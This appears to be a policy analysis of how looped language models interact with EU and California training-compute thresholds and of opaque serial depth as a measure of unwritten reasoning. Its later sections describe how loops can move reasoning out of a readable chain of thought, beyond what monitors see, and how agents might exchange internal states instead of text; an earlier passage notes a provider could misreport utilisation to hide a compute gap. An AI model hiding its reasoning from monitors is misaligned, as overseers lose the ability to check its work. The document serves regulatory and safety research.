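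The loop count can also change during a run. The Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the main training run starts and to keep checking the figure afterwards. Zhu and colleagues cut Ouro from eight loops to four during training. If they had reported a plan for eight loops throughout, the estimate for the smaller model would have been 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and the actual total about 30 per cent lower. Such an error matters only if a threshold lies between the two figures, but a developer who raised the loop count halfway through could cross a threshold that the original plan stayed under.

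### Do forward-only loops count?

With truncated backpropagation, the earlier loops produce no gradients, so a developer might argue that they don't contribute "directly" to parameter updates. Huginn's training compute exceeds 10²³ operations only if those loops are counted.

Huginn's training run comes to 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 156 billion per token, if every operation counts. Of its 32 loops, 24 run without a backward pass, and these use 2 × 24 × 1.5 billion = 72 billion FLOP per token. Excluding them leaves 84 billion FLOP per token and lowers the total to 6.7 × 10²². Using the exact size of the block and adding attention raises the totals to 1.4 × 10²³ and 7.6 × 10²², which are still on opposite sides of the threshold.

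The better reading is that the forward-only loops count. Training computes the update to a weight by multiplying an error signal by the weight's input. In the last 8 loops, that input is the state that the first 24 produced, so the update depends on those earlier loops. The definition of a full pass also supports this reading, because it covers all operations in the forward pass, whether or not the backward pass goes through them again. In an ordinary model, the forward pass doesn't compute gradients either, but it still accounts for two of the six operations in 6ND.

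Still, the word "directly" must exclude something, and no example in the guidelines settles this case. The question is much easier at the 10²⁵ threshold, where the broader measure applies, because the early loops are part of how the model learned what it can do and so contribute to its capabilities. They are also hard to exclude under California's wording, which refers to the computing power used to train the model and does not distinguish between operations by what they contributed. California also lacks the EU's exclusion for recomputed activations, so the same run could have a slightly higher count there than under the EU rules.

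### Models close to a threshold

The table compares the two ways of counting for the looped models discussed so far, using the earlier totals. The last row is a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens and runs 70 per cent of its weights twice.

| Model | Threshold | By 6ND | Operations counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²² (below) | 1.2 × 10²³ (above) |
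| Ouro 1.4B | 10²³ | 6.5 × 10²² (below) | 3.6 × 10²³ (above) |
| Ouro 2.6B | 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²³ (above) | 5.0 × 10²³ (above) |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 10²³ | 5 × 10²³ (above) | about 10²⁴ (above) |
| Hypothetical 100B | 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁴ (below) | 1.02 × 10²⁵ (above) |

Huginn and the smaller Ouro model appear to be below the threshold only because of the shortcut. Even above it, Huginn would not necessarily be a general-purpose model in law, because the 10²³ criterion is indicative and the European Commission makes an exception for models that meet it but can't competently do a wide range of tasks. Huginn scores only about six points better than guessing on MMLU, so it might well qualify for that exception. The Commission also raised the criterion after its public consultation because several of the smaller models it had used as examples came from academic and non-profit groups, and it didn't consider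 those models typical of the ones the Act should cover.

Conversely, a model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP still counts as general-purpose if it is unusually capable and general.

The hypothetical model is a cleaner case. Its 6ND estimate of 6 × 10²⁴ is well below the threshold for systemic risk, and a provider who relied on it wouldn't notify anyone. With the loops, the count is

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{13} \times (1 + 0.7) = 1.02 \times 10^{25}$$

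Article 51 needs no change to cover this model, because the threshold is set in training operations and the model's training reached it. Only the estimate of those operations was wrong. A threshold adjusted for loops would count the loops twice for every provider that had counted its operations correctly.

A model this close to the threshold could also fall on either side of it for ordinary reasons. With the 30 per cent margin, an honest estimate could be as low as 7.8 × 10²⁴, but 6 × 10²⁴ would be outside the margin. Providers must report their compute to two significant figures, so one with perfect records would report 1.0 × 10²⁵.

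A provider above the threshold can also try to show that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, and could cite looping in support. A repeated layer improves a model less than a new one does, so if the exponent of 0.46 held at this size, the hypothetical model would be about as good as an ordinary one trained with 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission could take this into account, since it considers benchmark results and invites providers to describe the architecture. It also compares the model with the most advanced ones of the time, which by late 2026 had probably used far more compute, so the provider might have a good case even without mentioning the loops. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

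Loops don't change the legal position of the largest models. OpenAI's training run for Astra would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP in one to two days and 10²⁶ in roughly nine to fifteen, based on the earlier estimate of what 100,000 Blackwell GPUs can do. Leaving loops out of the operation count can change whether a model is counted as above a threshold only if its true count exceeds that threshold by less than a factor of 1 + f(r − 1), which is at most two for a model with two loops.

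### Comparing two counts

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a study by outside experts on how to apply the 10²⁵ threshold. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend that providers report two estimates, one based on hardware and one on parameters. A large difference between them may indicate that a provider has broken the rules. (Two of the four authors, Heim and Sevilla, also worked on the 2022 guide that counted connections instead of parameters.)

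This check would catch the hypothetical model. Suppose its developer trained it on 5,000 H100 chips for 60 days. The Commission's own examples use a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for this chip. At 40 per cent utilisation:

$$5{,}000 \times (60 \times 86{,}400) \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4 \approx 1.03 \times 10^{25}$$

If the provider left out the loops, the parameter-based estimate would be 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and an official would see a gap of 70 per cent between the two estimates. The provider could try to hide the gap by reporting a utilisation of 23 per cent, which is poor for a large run but possible. If the provider included the loops, the two estimates would agree.

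The European Commission doesn't require providers to report compute by both methods, so they can choose either. It does ask them to document their assumptions and, when they notify a model, to describe how they estimated its compute. If that description contained only 6PD, an official would at least know what to ask.

Erben and colleagues also suggest that a notification include the length of the run, the number and type of chips, their expected utilisation and basic facts about the architecture, so that others can verify it. For a looped model, those facts would have to include the loop count, the share of the model that is looped and the number of loops in the backward pass. The researchers do not list these details, but they warn that there is no standard method for measuring training compute across different architectures.

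Another of their proposals, to investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, would work less well. A provider who reports 6ND for a looped model makes it look more efficient than it is, but only by a factor of 1.45 in the 8-billion-parameter example, which is hard to tell apart from the effect of better training data. If the provider counts correctly, the looped model performs worse than expected for its compute, and the check would not flag it.

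The study recommends raising the 10²⁵ threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year, so that it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The hypothetical model would then be a factor of ten below the threshold, but the same mistake would affect models whose 6ND estimate is between about 5.9 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues also worry that any definition of compute encourages designs that meet its wording but defeat its purpose. Looping makes this possible when the threshold is in parameters, but not when it is in operations, because every loop adds to the operation count.

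### Adding loops to someone else's model

Many companies modify models that others have trained, and the Act doesn't specify when that makes them providers with duties of their own. The European Commission says they become providers when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

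A loop conversion is likely to stay below the one-third threshold, since Z.ai's test conversion raised training compute by only about 10 per cent. A company that did the same to another developer's model would therefore not become the model's provider, although the converted model might be noticeably better at mathematics.

The Commission justifies a relative threshold by assuming that the compute for a given modification is proportional to the number of parameters. If the modification adds a loop, each token takes more compute than it did in the original training. Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model was originally trained without a loop on 10 trillion tokens, using 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and another company then converts it to run 70 per cent of its weights twice. The company reaches a third of the original compute after about 2 trillion tokens, compared with 3.3 trillion if it trains the model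 without the loop. A conversion that uses 10 per cent of the original compute covers about 0.6 trillion tokens.

If the company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model without systemic risk is instead a third of 10²³ FLOP, or 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. The 10 per cent conversion takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP, eighteen times as much, so under this threshold it would make the company a provider. Companies should rarely lack an estimate for open models, because developers often publish the parameter count and the number of training tokens. But if the original model already looped, the 6ND estimate from those figures is lower than the true compute. A third of it is then too low a threshold, and the company could conclude too early that it has become a provider.

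A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only its changes, unless the original model posed systemic risk. In that case, the modified model is also classed as posing systemic risk, and the company takes on the stricter duties for that class.

Some ways of adding loops fall outside the criterion because, like the method of Chen, Li and colleagues, they use no training compute. That method's gains are small, so the gap is minor for now. The criterion is only indicative, and the Commission could still treat a training-free modification as significant if it greatly changed a model's capabilities.

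### When the original developer adds them

The one-third rule doesn't apply to a developer that converts its own model. The European Commission counts everything the provider does after the main training run starts as part of the same model's life, whether before or after release. Z.ai's conversion of GLM-5 into GLM-5.4 would therefore count as continuing an existing model, despite its new version number and different architecture.

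This spares the developer the paperwork for a new model when it converts an existing one, although it has to keep the existing documentation up to date. However, the compute used for the conversion is added to the model's total. Suppose a developer trains an ordinary model with 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold for systemic risk, and later uses another 10 per cent to add a loop. The total is 1.045 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold. If a different company made the same conversion, it would have no duties as a provider under the one-third rule.

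Recital 111 leaves some doubt about conversions after release, since it refers to computation that improves a model "prior to deployment". A developer could argue that the compute used for a conversion does not count because the original model was already in use. The Commission's reading is broader, because it expects providers to monitor compute throughout a model's life. This reading also fits conversions better, as nobody has used the looped version before.

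### Computation in use

None of these thresholds covers the compute a model uses to answer users. With 32 loops, Huginn uses about 14 times as much compute per token as with one loop and solves far more mathematics problems, but both settings are legally the same model with the same training compute.

The EU count includes some forward passes in which a model generates text, but only if the text goes into its training. The same 32 loops therefore count under the broader measure when Huginn generates private training data, but not when it generates text for a customer.

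This gap also exists in models that don't loop. Erben and colleagues cite OpenAI's o1, which uses extra computation to reason before it answers, as a reason training compute has become a weaker guide to capabilities. A higher loop count also adds computation after training, but that computation produces no text that a provider could count.

The Commission can still designate a model whose training compute is below the threshold. Under recital 111, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a designation should rest on an overall assessment, which can cover the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and the number of its users. The Commission would have to assess the model at a particular loop count, and the result might not hold if the provider later raised that count.

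## What regulators could measure besides parameters and training compute

Training compute still works as a first filter for looped models if the count includes the loops. But it can't show how many loops a model will run in use, or how much reasoning the model can do without writing it down. Regulators could measure both separately. The most developed measure of unwritten reasoning is opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation a model can carry out without a readable intermediate step.

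### Training compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for training compute in 2024. They argued that it tends to rise with a model's capabilities, that developers can measure it easily and estimate it before a run starts, and that it tracks cost, so a threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply. They wanted regulators to use it only to identify models that deserve a closer look, and to use other evidence, such as capability tests, to decide what the developer must do.

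Most of the case for compute thresholds still holds for looped models. Loops take chip time, so compute still tracks cost, and a developer can still estimate the total from the number of loops it plans. But compute becomes a less reliable guide to capability. Schwethelm and colleagues found that a four-loop model is about as good as an ordinary one trained with 58 per cent of the compute, so a threshold will cover some looped models that are weaker than the ordinary models it was meant for. That error is fairly harmless if the threshold is used as a filter. Loops added late cause a worse error, because a threshold can miss a large gain in capability. Z.ai's test conversion added only about 10 per cent to training compute but, by the company's account, raised a mathematics score by more than half.

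Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's non-profit lab, published a criticism of compute thresholds in the same year. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, because better data and training methods let small models outperform larger ones. Looping can also change this relationship, but a factor of 1.7 at four loops is small beside the 44-fold gain in image recognition efficiency that Cotra relied on. Looping doesn't affect Hooker's doubt that compute tracks danger at all. With or without loops, a model trained on virus genomes may be dangerous at a level of compute where a chatbot is harmless.

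Looping strengthens an objection to training-compute thresholds that the philosopher Toby Ord raised in 2025. He pointed out that developers were getting better results by using more compute when a model answers, which these thresholds don't count. With a looped model, a provider can do this without generating extra tokens. The added compute is still modest. GLM-5.4's second pass adds about a third to the compute per token, whereas an ordinary model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 100-token answer uses about a hundred times as much compute as one that answers directly.

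### Operations per token and the range of loop counts

A regulator could ask developers to report the parameter count, the FLOP per token, and the lowest, usual and highest loop counts they allow. If developers also reported the share of parameters that are looped, the number of training tokens and the number of loops in the backward pass, anyone could recalculate the training compute.

For a mixture-of-experts model, the developer would also have to report the active parameters, because comparing the compute with total parameters wouldn't reveal a second pass like GLM-5.4's. If a model stops looping early on easy tokens, the developer would have to report an average as well as a maximum.

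Anyone can check these figures for an open model by reading its code. For a closed model, an auditor would have to see the code or measure how much computation the chips do while the model answers. The highest allowed loop count is a software setting, so a developer that releases its weights can't make users keep to it. For closed models, a regulator could require the provider to test the model again before going above the reported range. None of these figures measures danger. In the failed attempt at training Huginn, the model gained nothing from its 32 loops, yet its reported figures would have been the same as the successful model's.

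### Testing the model at its best loop count

Capability tests don't require counting parameters or compute, but the tester has to choose a loop count. A test at the usual loop count may understate what the model can do, so the tester should try several and report the best score. For the 8-billion-parameter model that runs half its weights four times, testing at one, two, four and eight loops takes 3.8 times as much compute as testing at four alone. Tests of harmful behaviour should report the worst result across the allowed loop counts, since Ouro gave more harmful answers at low ones. An outside evaluator would need direct control over the loop count, which providers don't usually offer to customers.

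These tests come late because the model has to exist first, and their scores depend on how hard testers work to get good answers out of it. A test that the developer can run during training would avoid part of that delay. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour better (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). Perplexity is e raised to the loss in nats, and lower is better. Pachocki didn't say what the first limit should be.

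Perplexity would show how much loops improve a model's predictions, without anyone having to count operations. For ordinary models trained on a trillion tokens, the Chinchilla law predicts a perplexity of about 7.7 with 8 billion parameters and 7.4 with 20 billion. The looped model, which matches the quality of an ordinary model with 11.6 billion parameters but uses the compute of one with 20 billion, would have a perplexity of about 7.6. But models split text into tokens differently, so a common limit would need a common unit, such as perplexity per character. It would also need a test text that no developer had trained on. Perplexity is also an average over all kinds of text, so it could hide an improvement confined to mathematics, where loops may help most.

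### The developer's size and spending

Some rules depend on a company's finances instead of its model. California's law reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Auditors can check revenue and research spending in a company's accounts, and neither figure depends on architecture, so a developer can't avoid these thresholds by looping its model.

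Supporters of this approach worry about the cost of compliance for small firms. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, made that complaint about safety legislation proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In an Axios article reprinted as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), he calls the requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and says they don't work for small custom models. A revenue threshold would exempt most of the firms he has in mind.

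A revenue threshold would exempt firms that can afford to train a powerful model. A hypothetical looped model with 100 billion parameters that just passes the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 5,000 H100 chips 60 days to train. That is 7.2 million chip-hours, or about $22 million at $3 an hour. Adding a loop to a finished model of that size would cost about $1.3 million if it took a tenth of the compute used to train the original model. A company with revenue far below any plausible threshold could pay for either.

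### Computation in use

Regulators could respond to Ord's objection by measuring the compute that a model uses to answer. Providers log how many tokens their models process, and multiplying that number by the FLOP per token at the loop count in use gives the total. A rule that counted only tokens would ignore looping, as 6ND does. The looped 8-billion-parameter model and an ordinary one of the same size would have the same token count for equally long answers, although the looped one would have used two and a half times as much compute.

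Cloud companies could check a provider's total inference compute against the chips it rents, but the total mostly reflects how popular a model is. Compute per answer is a better measure of how much work the model did on a problem. However, a user can split a hard problem across many requests, and nobody keeps logs for a model that people run on their own machines. Inference compute is probably more useful for estimating how much work AI systems do in total than for deciding which model needs oversight.

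### Opaque serial depth

An ordinary transformer can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row before it has to produce a token. If a problem needs more, some of the reasoning has to pass through the written chain of thought, where a monitor can read it. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind published a way to measure this limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*.

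A model can be treated as a circuit of simple operations, called gates. A gate may add or multiply two numbers, take the larger or smaller of them, or apply a function to a single number. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates that work in parallel don't add to the depth. Adding up n numbers in pairs takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up, so a sum of 4 numbers has depth 2 and a sum of 4,096 has depth 12. Making a model wider therefore barely increases its depth.

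A tiny network with one input, two middle layers of four units each, and one output has a depth of 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a function, which takes 2 steps. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds the results in pairs (2 steps), and applies a function (1 step), for a total of 4. The output multiplies (1 step) and adds (2 steps), for another 3.

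Many circuits can compute the same function f, and the shallowest one counts:

$$\text{depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \text{length}(P)$$

Here C is any circuit that computes f, and P is any path through it. The size of C may grow at most polynomially with the number of parameters. Without this limit, a table listing the answer to every possible input would count as a shallow circuit. Finding the shallowest circuit is intractable in general, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound from the model's actual layers.

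Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path of computation between one point that a person can read and the next. In an ordinary language model, these points are the input and every token the model produces. A thousand tokens of written reasoning therefore don't increase opaque serial depth much, because each token ends a path.

The table gives the results for Google's open Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length.

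| Model | Calculated by hand | Automatic calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Text length affects depth even less. The smallest model's depth is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so the full 32,768 tokens add only 120. Calculating the depth of a new architecture by hand takes several hours. The team's open-source calculator takes seconds but overestimates the depth by a little under 30 per cent.

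Brown-Cohen and colleagues also ran the calculator on a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters, of which 11 billion are active, and got a depth of 4,096. They conclude that a mixture of experts probably has a lower depth than a dense model. Much of the difference comes from the number of layers, which is 28 in their test model and 48 in Gemma 3 12B. But having fewer layers is partly a result of using experts, which add parameters within a layer instead of adding more layers.

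### How loops raise the depth

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI systems, gives a rough formula for its own version of the measure in an ordinary transformer:

$$\text{layers} \times \big(4\lceil \log_2 \text{width} \rceil + \lceil \log_2 \text{text length} \rceil + 17\big)$$

The brackets mean rounding up. A looped model sends each token through its repeated layers several times, and the state between loops isn't readable, so the number of layers in the formula becomes the effective depth. The parameter count doesn't appear at all. Applying the formula to looped models gives these approximate depths:

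| Model | Parameters stored | Loop count | Effective depth | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 8 billion | 1 | 32 | 2,600 |
| Running example | 8 billion | 4 | 80 | 6,400 |
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 1 | 8 | 650 |
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 32 | 132 | 10,700 |
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 64 | 260 | 21,100 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 2.6 billion | 1 | 48 | 3,600 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 2.6 billion | 4 | 192 | 14,600 |

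(The running example has an assumed width of 4,096. The text length is 4,096 tokens for Huginn and 32,768 for the others.) Redwood Research found none above 17,000 among open models with written reasoning. Huginn would pass that at about 52 loops, though it is far smaller than the largest of those models.

In ordinary models, depth has grown slowly. Redwood Research finds that across open models, depth rises roughly as the fourth root of active parameters. If active parameters grow as the square root of training compute, as the Chinchilla study recommends, depth grows as compute to the power ⅛. Doubling depth would then take 256 times the training compute, or three to four years at the recent growth rate of five times a year. But a developer can double depth for at most twice the compute by running the whole stack of layers twice. GLM-5.4's second pass through 28 of its 78 layers, if it has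 that many, adds as much depth as about a year and a half of ordinary growth.

Some looped models could give a monitor extra information. Huginn and Ouro can turn the state after any loop into a prediction of the next token, and a provider could log these predictions. Logging them wouldn't lower the opaque serial depth, because the next loop takes in the full state, not the logged prediction.

### Redwood Research's version

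Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the analyst decide which points in a model's computation count as readable. They suggest asking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from that point alone, and whether training pushed the model to write like a human there. A regulator would need a firmer rule, such as the one Redwood Research offers. Under that rule, roughly, a point counts as readable if the model learned to produce ordinary text, code or images there during pre-training, if its outputs still come from that vocabulary, and if nobody has since altered the model to treat them as another kind of data. Training also must not pass gradients back through the tokens.

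This rule counts written reasoning as readable even if later training turns it into gibberish. Redwood Research accepts this deliberately, so that a company can work out the depth before it trains anything. A comment on *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* argues that if a company promises only that its models will be monitorable, its staff will argue over ambiguous test results after the model is finished, when it is hard for the cautious side to win. A promise about architecture settles the question earlier.

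The two versions also count gates differently. Redwood Research lets a gate compute any function of two 32-bit values, so a single gate can often replace several of DeepMind's, and it caps the circuit at 10²⁶ gates instead of using a polynomial limit. For Gemma 3 1B, Redwood Research gets a depth of 1,954, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues get 4,490. A legal limit of, say, 10,000 would therefore mean little unless the law specified the version. Redwood Research recommends reporting a model's depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, calculated the same way, which removes most of the problem.

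This version of the depth measure has a known flaw because it counts steps that do hardly any computation. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, repeatedly rescales small tables of 16 numbers, which adds 12,200 to its depth without using any learned weights. Redwood Research says these steps obviously can't hide any reasoning and that a company could explain such a case to an auditor. Loops through full layers are different because they use learned weights and a lot of computation.

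Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (10 September 2026) asks companies to report the depth of all their general-purpose models, including research prototypes, that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Outside evaluators would verify the figures. They wouldn't need to see the architecture, since interviews with employees and a channel for whistleblowers could be enough. For looped models, the report should include the greatest depth in regular use. Redwood Research also considers the greatest depth at which the model would still work well to be informative, and this figure reveals unused loops.

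### Why depth doesn't measure capability

The automatic calculator for opaque serial depth needs only a model's architecture, so a network with random weights gets the same score as the finished model. The failed version of Huginn would likewise score the same as the successful one. At 32 loops, Huginn is deeper than many much larger models, yet it does only slightly better than guessing on MMLU. A shallow model that writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning can solve very hard problems, but its opaque serial depth stays low because the reasoning is written out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want this combination of a lot of sequential reasoning with very little of it hidden.

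Depth can't replace a capability threshold because it only limits how long a chain of reasoning could go unwritten. It doesn't show whether the model has learned to reason that long without writing. It also misses some risks from groups of models. Agents that already have deep recurrence could start exchanging internal states instead of text, which Redwood Research considers more dangerous, and their depth might hardly change.

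Regulators could test more directly by making the model answer without any written reasoning. Redwood Research suggests comparing how much a new design improves these scores with how much it improves scores overall. If looping raised scores without written reasoning much more than earlier advances did, the model would be doing more of its thinking unseen. But testers may not know how to get a model's best performance without written reasoning, or may train it so heavily for the test that they teach it new skills.

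### The two replies about Astra

After The Information reported that Astra loops, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Pachocki answered that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

By definition, a 32-layer block run twice has the same opaque serial depth as 64 different layers run once, so looping the block creates no more room for hidden reasoning than adding 32 new layers. The looped model may be easier to monitor, since its shared weights restrict what it can compute. An objection to Astra based on its room for hidden reasoning applies equally to an ordinary model of the same depth, which a rule against loops alone would not cover.

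The opposing reply is that competition could quickly push loop counts up. A developer fixes an ordinary model's depth before training and spends compute on every layer throughout the run. The developer of a looped model can train it at a low loop count and raise the count later, perhaps with a little extra training. Huginn, for example, trained with an average of 32 loops and later ran at 64. According to Kahn, several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might copy the technique and take it further.

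Both replies are right, but they apply to different measurements. The depth in use is what matters for Astra as OpenAI runs it today, and Pachocki's statement is reassuring if accurate. It is less reassuring when Astra is compared with OpenAI's recent models, which Redwood Research thinks may have been no deeper than GPT-4, or somewhat shallower. In that case, Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. To assess the risk that OpenAI later increases the depth, a regulator would need to know the highest loop count at which the model still improves. Experiments so far suggest that the benefit fades after a few loops, which would limit the incentive to add more, but nobody has published such a test on a model of Astra's size.

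### What companies and regulators had adopted by December 2026

No regulator, standards body or company appears to have adopted a limit on opaque serial depth or a duty to disclose loop counts. Redwood Research's proposal doesn't name a company that has agreed to it.

The nearest thing to an industry position came in January 2026, before the Astra report, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped found. *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advised developers to prefer, all else equal, architectures that need a written chain of thought for long sequential reasoning, until other methods give similar insight into models. The advice sets no numerical limit, so a company could add a few loops and still claim to follow it. After the Astra report, Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard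 and said that it would need "thoughtful technical specifications", according to Kahn.

Korbak, Carroll and Baker announced that OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, would include two related measures starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Monitorability is how well a reader of the chain of thought can tell what the model is doing, and controllability is how far the model can shape that text when asked to. Both measure outcomes, so they should pick up a loss of readable reasoning whether loops or something else caused it, but they require a finished model. OpenAI's earlier tests found that models were easier to monitor when they wrote longer chains of thought, so these scores are worth watching in any looped model that writes less.

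The broader proposals of late November were about capability and the pace of development. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, according to Ya Libnan's reprint. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Amodei's outline for legislation includes mandatory safety thresholds, independent testing and outside evaluators with "employee-like access" to AI companies. Evaluators with such access could read a loop count from the code, although neither proposal, as reported, mentions architecture.

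Pachocki's statement about Astra is so far the closest any leading company has come to disclosing its model's depth.
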